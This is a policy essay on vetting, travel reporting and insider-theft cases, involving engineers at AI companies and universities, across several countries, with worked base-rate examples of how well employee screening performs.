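The NSA has tried to control outside research on cryptography before. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, wrote to warn the institute that presenting papers at a coming symposium might break arms export law. He gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. The agency's director later denied that it had tried to suppress the research. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the institute went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would defend the presenters. The government took no action.

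In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, to keep his encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. It withdrew the order that June, after public protests. In 1980 the NSA objected to research proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, because publishing the results could harm national security. The National Science Foundation funded both men anyway, after negotiating terms for reporting sensitive results.

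The agency also sought a law to limit publication but did not get one, according to The Encryption Compendium. A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers. It rejected the idea, partly because its members had no clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. It proposed instead that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. Authors who disagreed with the agency could appeal to a committee of five, three of them chosen by the President's science adviser, and could publish regardless of the outcome. Davida, the only dissenter, feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. He also doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied to real systems.

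The compulsion he feared did not happen. By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases ended. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. Voluntary review was still in effect in 1996, when the National Research Council found that the NSA had requested few changes and that academic research had suffered no apparent lasting harm.

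This record supports the "first look" proposal, which resembles voluntary review, more than it supports clearances, because the NSA reviewed what researchers wrote and did not decide who could do the research. Shamir, the third inventor of RSA, was an Israeli then working at MIT, and a clearance rule could have kept him out of the research.

The agency has a stronger case for early access now than it had in 1980. Wallerstein described a field of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and AI models can search for weaknesses much faster. The discoveries OpenAI and Anthropic reported may be close to the blockbuster the NSA feared. But an AI company is less free to refuse than a professor was. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so a company that needs permission for its next release may treat a request from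 the NSA as an order. The company's cryptographers would have no appeals committee like the one the study group designed for academics.

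## Travel rules for scientists who hold no clearance

A government can control scientists' travel without giving them clearances. The United States and Taiwan both have travel rules for people whose work is sensitive but unclassified, and Texas has stricter rules for state employees. The Netherlands has drafted a law that would screen people who do sensitive but unclassified work but not regulate their travel.

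The same family visit can bring very different duties under these rules. An engineer who trains AI models and holds no clearance might fly to Chengdu every Lunar New Year to spend two weeks with her parents. She grew up and studied there and is now a citizen of the country where she works. If she worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, none of these rules would require her to report the trip, because they apply to people who work for the state, receive state funding, or work at research institutions.

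### Federal grants and the Energy Department's laboratories

National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021, directs federal agencies to require a research security program from institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding. *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (Prabhakar, 2024), which the White House science office issued three and a half years later, applies the requirement to universities, nonprofit research institutes and federally funded research centers, but not to companies. The guidelines do encourage agencies to set similar rules for other recipients above the threshold, so an AI company with enough federal research money could face such rules without a new law.

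The guidelines require institutions to give security training at least once every six years to researchers who go abroad for work. Institutions must also record work trips, including trips to teach or attend conferences, but only for people on research awards where the funding agency has decided that the risk warrants it. They do not have to record family visits or holidays. The guidelines do not require approval for any trip and set no fine for travelers. The institution promises the government that it meets these requirements, and its funding is at risk if the promise is false.

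SRAI (2024), a society of research administrators, told its members that it was hard to say how many researchers the rules would affect, because each agency chooses which projects they cover. Institutions have a year to start the training once a federal agency publishes a course, but COGR, an association of research universities, still listed that course as pending in September 2025.

If the engineer worked at an American university on a federal grant, her university might have to record a conference in Vienna but not her family visit to Chengdu. The Chengdu visit is the greater counterintelligence risk, since Chinese officials can approach her or her parents far more easily there. But one reason to record conferences is that loyal researchers may say too much at them, which worried experts whom RAND consulted. Prabhakar also requires that the programs not single people out by national origin,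 and a duty to report family visits to China would come close to doing that.

The Energy Department is stricter with its 17 national laboratories, where most staff work for contractors. These contractor employees need approval for official trips abroad whether or not they hold a clearance. SEAD 3 governs private trips but covers only cleared staff, so an uncleared laboratory engineer could visit her parents abroad as freely as a university engineer could.

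Professors who receive the department's money also have a duty to disclose, even if they never enter a laboratory. The University of Oregon's *Updates on Federal Actions Related to Research* tells researchers with Energy Department funding to disclose sponsored travel of any amount. The engineer would have to disclose her ticket to Chengdu if a Chinese university bought it, but not if she bought it herself. The rule is aimed at financial ties, which a university can check against invoices and bank records more easily than it can check where someone spent a holiday.

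### Texas bans work trips and wants notice of private ones

Texas goes much further with its own employees. Governor Greg Abbott's *Executive Order No. GA-48 relating to the hardening of state government* (November 2024) forbade staff of public universities, and of state agencies whose heads he appoints, to travel for work to any country on the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries. The list names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and, rather than Venezuela itself, the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro, so universities disagree about how the order applies to Venezuela. Tarleton State University's *What is Texas Executive Order GA-48?* exempts private trips there, while UT Austin's *Compliance Reminders* lists Venezuela among the countries for which the university requires forms.

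Private trips remain legal, but employees of public universities and 11 named agencies must notify their employer beforehand and report the dates and purpose afterwards. Each university adds its own details. Texas Woman's University, in its *Foreign Adversary Nations Travel Form*, asks for 30 days' notice and a report within seven days of return. If applied literally, the notice period is impossible to meet in a family emergency, such as a parent's stroke. On the UT System form, travelers report whether any representative of an adversary country approached them or offered them gifts. UT Austin requires the forms from students as well as staff, and restricts the use of electronic devices on the trip.

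Abbott's order doesn't estimate how many people it covers. Texas's public universities alone employ well over 100,000, although only those who visit a listed country must report. The same rule applies to a university's librarians and its nuclear engineers, because it depends on where they travel rather than what they know. The order states no penalty for an employee who fails to report.

Texas lawmakers added two laws in 2025, both in force since that September. *H.B. No. 127* requires each public university to set up a program in which a research security office approves certain work trips in advance, based on their risk. The university must keep records of work trips to adversary countries for at least three years and give its governing board a yearly list of the travelers and the institutions they visited. A university may not spend its state appropriation until its board has certified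 compliance.

The same law requires universities to screen people before hiring them for research or giving them research data. The screening covers foreign citizens without a green card and anyone, including Americans, with at least a year of training or employment in an adversary country. The engineer would be covered despite her American passport because of her degree from Chengdu. A university that rejects someone after screening must give that person's name to a law enforcement agency chosen by the governor or the university's board. An innocent applicant could be reported because of a former employer, which is a much more serious consequence than having to file a travel form. Screening won't begin until the academic year after a new state council adopts standards for it.

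According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the other Texas law bars employees of state agencies and local governments from accepting travel or lodging that a foreign adversary pays for because of their position. They must also report every interaction with a person acting on an adversary's behalf to the Texas Ethics Commission within 30 days, and they had to report contacts from the six months before the law took effect. Breaking either rule is a state jail felony, punishable by 180 days to two years in jail, which is the harshest penalty in the state's travel rules.

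The Texas Ethics Commission (2025) named only China, Iran, Russia and North Korea as adversaries under this law. A professor who goes to Havana must therefore tell her university about the trip, but she need not tell the commission if she meets a Cuban official there. The University of North Texas also asks staff to send contact reports to its compliance office, but this does not replace the report to the commission (*Overview of Executive Order GA-48 at UNT*).

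If the engineer worked at UT Austin, she could visit her parents after filling in a form, but could not attend a machine-learning conference in Shanghai for her job. The contact rule would probably worry her more, because it covers "each interaction" and the border officer who checks her passport in Chengdu acts on behalf of the Chinese government. No sensible prosecutor would charge her for not reporting him, but because the penalty is jail, she has good reason to report everyone or stay at home.

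A dishonest employee would have less to fear, because universities cannot see border records and depend on what travelers tell them. Someone who wanted to meet people from a Chinese laboratory could report the trip as a family visit, or leave it unreported and fly through Seoul.

In January 2025, the faculty's Academic Freedom Council at Texas A&M University told the provost in *Academic Freedom and GA-48* (2025) that a duty to report personal trips was a significant violation of freedom and privacy. The council also complained that approval of high-risk foreign projects had taken months in some cases. It added that in many projects the data came from the adversary country to Texas, so Texas would lose more knowledge than it protected by stopping the work. That May, members of the faculty senate asked about visiting relatives in the listed countries, but no administrator attended to answer,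 according to WTAW's *Texas A&M Faculty Concerns About Visiting Family*. These complaints come from one university and don't show whether the rules have stopped a theft, but they do show that delay and uncertainty began before the university had finished its plan for carrying out the order.

### Taiwan requires permission, even after the job ends

Taiwan requires scientists in certain fields to get government permission before they travel to China. Its legislature amended the law on relations with China in May 2022, and the rule took effect on April 28, 2023, according to Taiwan News. It covers people who work on "national core technologies" in projects that the government has commissioned, subsidized or invested in above a certain level (Taipei Times, 2022). They need permission to enter China for any reason, even to change planes, and the requirement can last up to three years after they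 stop the work, according to Hetherington's *‘Core tech’ travel limits to start soon*. People who go without permission face a fine of NT$2 million to NT$10 million, or roughly $65,000 to $325,000.

The government adopted these controls after Hestia Power, a chip designer partly owned by a state-backed research institute, unexpectedly closed in February 2021 and its key technology and staff moved to a Shanghai company with almost the same name. DIGITIMES describes this as a case that prompted officials to tighten the rules.

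The number of people covered depends on how many publicly funded projects involve a listed technology. Mao, Yu and Tien (2026), in *Taiwan Trends and Developments*, explain that agencies identify everyone who has worked on such projects in the past three years and tell them to apply before traveling. The first list came out in December 2023, more than seven months after the rule took effect, and included 22 technologies in fields such as semiconductors, space and information security. The government later added ten more. Chung and Chin reported when the rule began that it applies to state-funded work. Employees on purely private projects are free to travel, so even in Taiwan the rule would not cover staff at an AI company that paid for its own research.

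Of these rules, this one is by far the most burdensome for the engineer, now a Taiwanese citizen on a state-funded chip project. She must ask permission to visit her parents every Lunar New Year, and if officials refuse and she goes anyway, she could be fined several years' salary. An American with a clearance is no longer subject to SEAD 3 once she gives up her access, but the Taiwanese engineer may have to keep asking for three years after she resigns. This makes the rule more like an exit ban, although the penalty is a fine rather than arrest at the airport.

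Applying the travel rule for three years after staff leave makes sense for security, because an engineer remembers a chip design long after leaving the job. The rule might also have hindered the Hestia move if the company had received enough public funding, since its staff would have needed permission to go to Shanghai. But a fine does little to deter someone who emigrates and keeps no property in Taiwan.

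A spy or a recruiter doesn't need the engineer to travel to China, either. While lawmakers considered the rule, Taiwanese officials also worried about Chinese companies posing as Hong Kong or other foreign firms to poach staff and steal technology, according to the Taipei Times. Such a company can hire her in Taiwan or meet her in Tokyo. She could also fly on from Tokyo to China, and her passport would not show the visit, because Chinese border officers admit Taiwanese visitors on a separate travel permit.

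Taiwan keeps widening its travel controls. In June 2025, officials who needed approval included political appointees, people in security or confidential work, and civil servants from grade 11 upwards (Taipei Times, 2025). That December, the cabinet approved a bill to add legislators and lower-ranking civil servants, even those who do no classified work (Taipei Times, 2025). A travel rule limited to the most sensitive AI staff would probably face similar pressure to expand. Taiwan is an extreme case, though, because China claims the island and threatens to take it by force, so Taiwanese citizens may accept limits that Californians would not.

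### The Dutch plan to check people and not trips

The Netherlands has proposed screening people without controlling where they travel. The draft *Wet screening kennisveiligheid*, which the Dutch government opened for public comment in April 2025, would require researchers, students and technical staff to pass a check before getting access to sensitive technology at a university or research institute. Officials expected about 8,000 checks a year, according to Security Management's *Screening voor wetenschappers die met sensitieve kennis willen werken*. In the same article, the minister, Van Weel, said that foreign powers send researchers to the Netherlands and also put pressure on people already there.

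If the engineer worked at a Dutch university, she would go through the check before joining a sensitive project, and her ties to China might well come up. Once she passed, she could fly to Chengdu every year without telling anyone. If she failed, she could not join the project, but she could still travel freely.

The plan has run into serious trouble. In June 2026, in the Dutch government's *Stand van zaken screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), the education minister told parliament that screening on this scale was not feasible, and that the government was studying a narrower version. An AI company that wanted to vet its staff would meet several of the same difficulties:

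- **Defining the sensitive work.** The draft did not say precisely enough where screening was necessary. Institutions might have had to request far more checks than planned, and the resulting queues would have driven away the researchers they wanted to hire.
- **Finding people who can judge.** Few experts understand the latest research, national security and foreign politics at once, and those few are scattered among different organizations.
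- **Keeping the list secret.** Universities would have had to publish which of their departments required screening, and so show foreign spies where to look. The minister wants the government to choose the departments instead.
- **Covering partners.** Screening achieves little if a university checks its half of a joint project while the company's half sees the same technology unchecked.

The Dutch governing parties wanted to screen only researchers from outside the European Union. The minister reported that this limit would not survive a court challenge, so any screening law will have to cover Dutch citizens as well. That makes the system larger and more expensive but avoids the main weakness of a rule based on nationality.

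Even under a narrower law, Justis, the agency that would carry out the checks, cannot start before 2028, according to Ad Valvas' *Screening of foreign students and researchers still years away* (2026). In late 2025 the government gave institutions €17.6 million to help pay for isolating their sensitive work, which they need to do before anyone can sensibly decide whom to screen. A frontier AI company has an advantage because it can already isolate its model weights, but it has less of an advantage with its training methods.

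An inspector general found two officials overseeing the Pentagon's vetting of professors for 27,000 research awards, Sternstein reported. If they had reviewed each award once a year, each official would have had to handle more than 50 every working day. Reviewers also have to weigh the funding and affiliations that each professor has disclosed, because a paper written with a scientist in China is not enough to deny a professor money.

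The Pentagon has turned to AI screening, but people still have to check the results. If the program flagged even 5 percent of the awards and only two people checked them, they would have 1,350 cases to review. A travel rule would give these reviewers more records to read in the same amount of time.

### One engineer, two trips

| Where she works | Two weeks with her parents in Chengdu | A work conference in Shanghai | What a breach can cost |
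|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI company, no clearance | No duty under these rules | No duty under these rules | Nothing |
| US university with federal funding | No duty | The university keeps a record if her award requires it | The university's funding |
| Energy Department laboratory, no clearance | No duty | She needs approval | Discipline by her employer |
| Public university in Texas | Notice before, report after | Forbidden | No stated penalty for the trip; jail for failing to report official contacts |
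| State-funded core technology in Taiwan | Permission | Permission | NT$2 million to NT$10 million |
| Dutch university, under the 2025 draft | No duty after screening | No duty after screening | Not applicable to travel |

The strictness of these rules depends little on how much damage the engineer could do. At a frontier AI company, she might be able to copy a model worth billions of dollars but would not have to report either trip, while a Texas librarian has to report the visit to Chengdu. Governments began with the people they already paid, because an employer or funder can attach conditions without justifying a general limit on travel. To reach AI companies in the same way, the US government would have to attach conditions to contracts, grants or access to government computing. Otherwise, it would need a law that applied directly to private employees.

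### Senator Hawley's bill

Earlier proposals from RAND and the SL5 Task Force treat travel limits as security measures that a company would apply to its own staff. U.S. Senator Josh Hawley (Republican of Missouri) introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* on January 29, 2025, days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model. The bill would instead use federal criminal law against cooperation with China, which would affect travel even though the bill does not mention it.

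The bill would bar "United States persons" from doing AI research in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, or with any Chinese university, laboratory or company. They could not pass on "information relating to research" on AI within China, or directly to a Chinese citizen who works for such an institution. An individual who broke these rules would face a fine of up to $1 million, lose any federal license, contract, grant or public benefit, and be ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years. A company could be fined up to $100 million.

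The engineer could still spend Lunar New Year in Chengdu without notifying anyone. But if she fixed a training run from her parents' home there, she would be doing AI research in China. If an old classmate who taught at a Chinese university asked about her work, she could break the law by answering honestly.

The ban on passing information to Chinese researchers would also apply at conferences outside China, since it has no geographical limit, and it makes no exception for published work. An American who explained her own published paper to a professor from Beijing's Tsinghua University at a poster session in Vancouver would apparently commit an offense. Existing export law, by contrast, does not restrict published research.

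The bill could also make it illegal to take some phones and laptops to China. It would ban the export to China of technology that could contribute to AI, and its definition includes processors, hard drives and operating systems made to run AI. Many new phones and laptops would fit that description. Willful violations would carry the criminal penalties of existing export law, which allow up to 20 years in prison. Hawley probably did not intend to criminalize tourists for carrying phones, and the Commerce Department could write exceptions into its regulations, but the bill contains none.

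The research ban would also affect different people than the June 2026 order does. The bill defines a United States person to include citizens, green card holders and American companies, but apparently not an engineer on a work visa. At that poster in Vancouver, the American would be breaking the law while her Chinese colleague on a visa might not be, although their employer could still be liable. Green card holders would run the greatest risk, because the bill would make the offense an aggravated felony under immigration law, and a conviction could lead to deportation.

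Hawley's bill is better targeted than a travel rule in one respect. A secret does the same damage whether an engineer reveals it in Chengdu or in Vancouver, and the bill punishes the disclosure wherever it happens. But the law against stealing trade secrets for a foreign government already does that for information worth protecting, so the bill mainly adds a ban on sharing everything else. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, warned that the bill could stifle American innovation and weaken the technical lead it was meant to protect. American researchers also learn from Chinese ones, including from the method DeepSeek had just published.

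The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2025) lists no cosponsors and no amendments. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

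## What vetting and travel reports would have caught

Only a few cases of alleged theft by AI company staff are public, but they allow a rough test of the rules described so far. In 2025 xAI accused one of its engineers of taking its secrets to OpenAI, a case that involved no foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recording device in a conference room.

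The employers could have applied four kinds of rule to these men. A citizenship rule would admit only Americans, as the clearance system does. An export-law rule would restrict foreign persons, a category that excludes green card holders. A background check would examine an employee's past, either only at hiring or also every year or two afterward. A travel rule would require employees to report foreign trips. The timing of a warning matters as much as its content, because a warning after the theft helps only the investigators.

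### The recording device at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that he had graduated from MIT in 2016 and worked at Meta for five years.

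On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that searches the company's offices for listening devices found one in a conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with the government. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier, and called the FBI. The company then installed a camera, which filmed Alfozan entering the room and checking the hiding place on October 5, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He had no authority to use the room. FBI agents arrested him on October 9, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

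Prosecutors charged him with one offense, using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It also said it had evidence that he planned to place more devices around the building, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026).

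In a court filing on October 18, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They left open whether he wanted the recordings for his own business prospects, for a foreign government or for both, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) describes another filing, which alleges that he searched internal documents for executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and for the names of those likely to meet Saudi ministers.

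Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, prosecutors say the Saudi government booked the family's flights and that his wife and son left without him after the arrest. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether it would still do so if bail were $10 million, and called the offer problematic. On October 19 he ordered Alfozan held as a flight risk.

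Five weeks later Tse ordered his release. The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or worked for Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors had replied that their investigation was incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said on November 24, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported. He set a $1 million bond, half of it guaranteed by three friends, and required Alfozan to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release because of his ties to Saudi officials, and a hearing was set for December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged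 OpenAI Spy*. No jury has heard the case, so any lesson from it depends on allegations that may turn out to be wrong.

If the allegations are true, a citizenship rule would have prevented the crime by keeping Alfozan out of OpenAI 14 months earlier. It would have worked without anyone learning anything about him, and it would have excluded every other noncitizen too. The rule would have had to cover his job on OpenAI's platform for AI agents. A rule limited to people who handle model weights might not have applied to him.

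In 2019 federal prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia by giving its officials information about Twitter users, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged*. A citizenship rule would have excluded Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen who had already fled the United States when he was charged, but not Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen whom a jury convicted in 2022.

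An export-law rule might have applied to Alfozan, depending on his immigration status, which the FBI did not specify when it announced the arrest. If he had a green card, the rule would not have applied. If he was on a work visa, OpenAI would have needed a license to show him any technology whose export to Saudi Arabia the government controls. The rule would have made little difference either way, because OpenAI already barred him from the room.

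A background check in July 2025 would have found that he had a good degree and had spent five years at a large American company. He might have named the Saudi royal if the employer had asked about foreign contacts and the two already knew each other. Prosecutors learned about his contacts partly from WhatsApp messages, which an employer cannot access in a background check.

A duty to report foreign contacts fits this case better than any of the four rules. The draft SL5 standard includes one, and it would clearly cover repeated job offers to an engineer from a foreign royal. An honest engineer would report the offers, and the company could then advise him or keep him away from Saudi business. The duty would be less useful against an engineer who meant to bug his employer, because he would probably not report the offers.

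Travel reports would have helped less. The flight to Riyadh was due to leave 12 days after OpenAI found the device, so a report would have been useful only if he had booked and reported the trip well in advance. Reports of earlier visits home, if he made any, would have looked like those of any Saudi with relatives in Saudi Arabia. A rule like Texas's would not have covered the trips, because Saudi Arabia is not on the list of foreign adversaries.

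OpenAI found the device by searching the room, which works regardless of the culprit's nationality or how well he lies. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers drew a similar lesson after the arrest, saying that AI companies need tighter controls on which employees can reach sensitive information.

### Linwei Ding's five months in China

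Ding's case is the best support for travel reporting. Ding, a Chinese citizen who lived in Newark, California, joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centers. In March 2024, prosecutors charged him with four counts of stealing trade secrets and alleged that he was secretly working for two Chinese technology companies at the time, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. They later added charges of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft.

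The indictment gives an unusually exact sequence of events:

- **May 2022:** Ding began taking confidential Google files.
- **June 2022:** A young Chinese technology company offered him the post of chief technology officer.
- **October 2022 to March 2023:** He spent five months in China, where he met investors to raise money for that company.
- **By May 2023:** He had founded his own AI company in China and was running it.
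- **November 2023:** He presented his company to investors at a conference in Beijing.
- **December 2023:** While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google office in the United States to make it look as if he was at work. Google discovered some of the copying and then learned about his company.
- **January 2024:** FBI agents searched his home shortly before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

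He never told Google about his work for either company.

A citizenship rule would have kept Ding out of Google in 2019, three years before the theft. His case is a strong example for supporters of such rules, because he was a citizen of the country that gained from the crime. The export-law rule again depends on whether he had a green card. If he did not, Google would have needed a license before showing him chip technology controlled for China, and officials might have refused it. However, a license only covers what an employee may see at work, so an engineer who had one could still steal the same files.

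The charges describe nothing before 2022 that a background check at hiring could have found. A repeated check would have been more likely to find something, because company founders usually appear in business records. If Google had repeated its checks as often as the SL5 draft requires, it might have run one in the second half of 2023. That check might have found his company, but only after he had taken most of the files.

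A travel report would have given the earliest warning. If Google had required advance notice of private travel, Ding would have had to report in October 2022 that he was going to China for five months. That was about five months after the theft began and 14 months before Google discovered it. A five-month stay, unlike a two-week visit to parents at Lunar New Year, gives a reviewer reason to ask questions. A reviewer who then looked at Ding's recent activity on Google's network might have stopped the second half of the theft.

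This assumes that Ding would have told the truth about the trip, or that Google would have noticed if he had not. He let a colleague scan his badge while he was in China, so he would probably have lied on a form too. He could have reported two weeks with relatives and then asked for an extension. A false report can still be useful, because a company can often check it against where the employee logs in, and can dismiss someone for lying about a trip long before it can prove a theft. Even without a report, Google could have checked whether Ding was logging in from China while his badge was being scanned in California.

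### A dispute between two American companies

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, in federal court in California, alleging that he took confidential information about its chatbot, Grok, after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling about $7 million of xAI shares. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI for OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that complaint because xAI had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to file a new version.

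None of the four rules is aimed at this kind of theft. An American citizen can take secrets from one California company to another as easily as a foreigner can, without crossing a border. Export law does not treat a transfer between two American companies as an export unless a foreign person receives the technology. A background check at hiring would have found nothing, because the alleged theft came at the end of the job.

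Financial monitoring might have picked up the share sale. But employees of AI companies sell shares to buy houses and pay taxes, so a sale would have meant little until he resigned. A company could protect itself better by cutting an employee's access as soon as he accepts a job with a competitor.

People who favor clearances can fairly answer that a secret which moves from xAI to OpenAI stays in the United States. They are concerned about China, and clearance systems don't exist to protect one company's profits from another. The case still matters to them because, if engineers carry secrets between companies, a foreign service can steal xAI's methods from whichever company guards them worst. Vetting at one company would therefore stop protecting its secrets once an engineer took them to another.

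| | Alfozan, OpenAI (alleged) | Ding, Google (convicted) | Li, xAI (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship rule | Excludes him in July 2025 | Excludes him in 2019 | Not aimed at this kind of theft |
| Export-law rule | No effect if he had a green card | No effect if he had a green card; otherwise perhaps a license for chip files | No effect on a transfer between Americans |
| Background check at hiring | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
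| Repeated check | The Saudi contact, if he disclosed it | His own company, from about May 2023 | The share sale, shortly before he left |
| Travel report | A one-way flight, probably too late | Five months in China, from October 2022 | Nothing |

These cases are public because someone detected them. An agent trained by a foreign service might leave fewer traces in business records and would have a more convincing explanation for each trip, so the rules would probably be less effective against him than against Ding.

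### Cleared Americans who spied

The citizenship rule does best in the table, but it can only exclude foreigners, so its supporters need to know how often vetted Americans spy. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), a study for the Defense Department, covers 173 Americans who spied or tried to spy between 1947 and 2007, some of whom had no clearance. That is about three a year, in decades when several million people at a time held clearances. The figure is only partly reassuring, because it leaves out uncaught spies and nobody can say how many Americans would have spied without vetting.

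Herbig found that spies had changed since the Cold War. About two-thirds of those who began after 1990 volunteered their services, so no recruiter had to approach them at a conference or on a trip. Around 80 percent received no money, which makes debt a weaker warning sign than the clearance rules imply. Roughly a third were naturalized citizens, and more than half had relatives or close friends abroad. This gives some support to the government's questions about foreign ties, but an employer needs to know how many people with foreign ties become spies, which Herbig's study of spies doesn't show. That share is tiny, because millions of Americans have relatives abroad.

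The best-known cases show that a cleared spy can go undetected for years. Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, so no check at hiring could have caught him. He passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. A colleague reported his sudden wealth in 1989, yet the FBI did not arrest him until 1994. The CIA had a travel rule, but in 1992 Ames told the agency he was going to Colombia to visit his mother-in-law and used the trip as cover to meet his Russian handler in Venezuela.

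When the Defense Intelligence Agency hired Ana Montes in 1985, she was already working for Cuba and had secretly visited the country that year. Investigators cleared her, and she spied for 16 years. Robert Hanssen of the FBI sold secrets to Moscow, with interruptions, from 1979 to 2001, and the bureau never gave him a polygraph. Both were born American citizens, although Montes was born on a US Army base in Germany.

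Leaks by cleared staff have continued. In October 2024, top-secret documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran appeared online, and prosecutors charged Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, under the Espionage Act. The Intercept (2024) reported that a judge kept him in jail before trial because she feared he would disclose more. He later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to just over three years. Prosecutors did not accuse him of working for a foreign state, but if a company's model weights appeared online, any foreign state could obtain them.

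Vetting may have excluded or discouraged many people who would have spied, and they do not appear in any study, so these cases don't show that clearances are useless. They are a reason not to treat a clearance as proof of loyalty. Ames, Hanssen and Montes did so much damage partly because their colleagues assumed that the vetting had worked. An AI company that cleared its researchers and then relaxed its controls on copying weights could end up less secure than before.

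### Five insiders among 5,000 employees

Insiders are rare, so even a good check is hard to use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company has 5,000 employees, five of whom would steal for a foreign state. A check of everyone's contacts, finances and travel catches three of the five and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other employees.

Five percent of the 4,995 innocent employees is about 250, so the company has a list of 253 people, of whom three, or one in 84, are insiders. Dismissing everyone on the list would cut 250 innocent employees and still leave two insiders at the company, while ignoring the list because nearly everyone on it is innocent would leave all five.

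The sensible course is to look more closely at the 253. Suppose investigators interview them all, clear 95 percent of the innocent ones and recognize two of the three insiders. About a dozen innocent people and two insiders would remain under suspicion, so about one in seven suspects would be guilty. At 20 hours a case, this would take roughly 5,000 hours, or almost three investigators working for a year. A company with billions of dollars at stake can afford that. Most alerts from the government's continuous vetting of clearance holders also turn out to be harmless.

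How much being flagged harms an employee depends on what happens between the flag and the interview. Answering questions for an hour and returning to work does little harm, but an employee who loses access for six months may miss the project her career depends on, even if investigators eventually clear her.

The false alarms would also fall unevenly. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees have close relatives in China or another rival state, and 200 of the 250 false alarms concern them. One in five of them would come under suspicion, compared with about one in 80 of everyone else. If the company repeated the check every year, it would probably flag many of the same people again, because their relatives would still live there.

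Checking only people with valuable access produces fewer false alarms per insider caught if insiders are more common in that group, as they would be if foreign services concentrated on it. Suppose the company checks only the 100 employees who can copy model weights, and one of them is an insider. The check would wrongly flag about five people and have a 60 percent chance of catching the insider. That is roughly eight false alarms for each insider caught, compared with more than 80 if the company checked the whole staff. This is a strong argument for graded vetting, though the company would miss any insider outside the 100. Someone without access to the weights could still use a device to record a conversation, which was Alfozan's alleged target.

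Deterrence makes the check look less effective in the company's records than it is. Suppose two of the five insiders never try to steal anything because they expect the company to notice. If the check catches the other three at the same rate as before, it finds about two of them, and the company avoids about four thefts. Its records would show only two insiders caught and the same 250 false alarms. A company that caught nobody could not tell from its records alone whether the check had deterred every insider or was useless.

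Deterrence probably works best on people who are tempted but undecided, such as an engineer with a lucrative offer from abroad. It works less well on a trained agent, and hardly at all on someone facing police threats against their parents. It can also backfire if employees see that a colleague lost her project after reporting a suspicious approach, because the next person will keep quiet about the things the company most needs to hear.

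### What the companies already do

The gain from new rules is only what they add to what companies already do. In the invented example, if the company's existing monitoring would find two of the three insiders anyway, the new check catches one more and still raises 250 false alarms.

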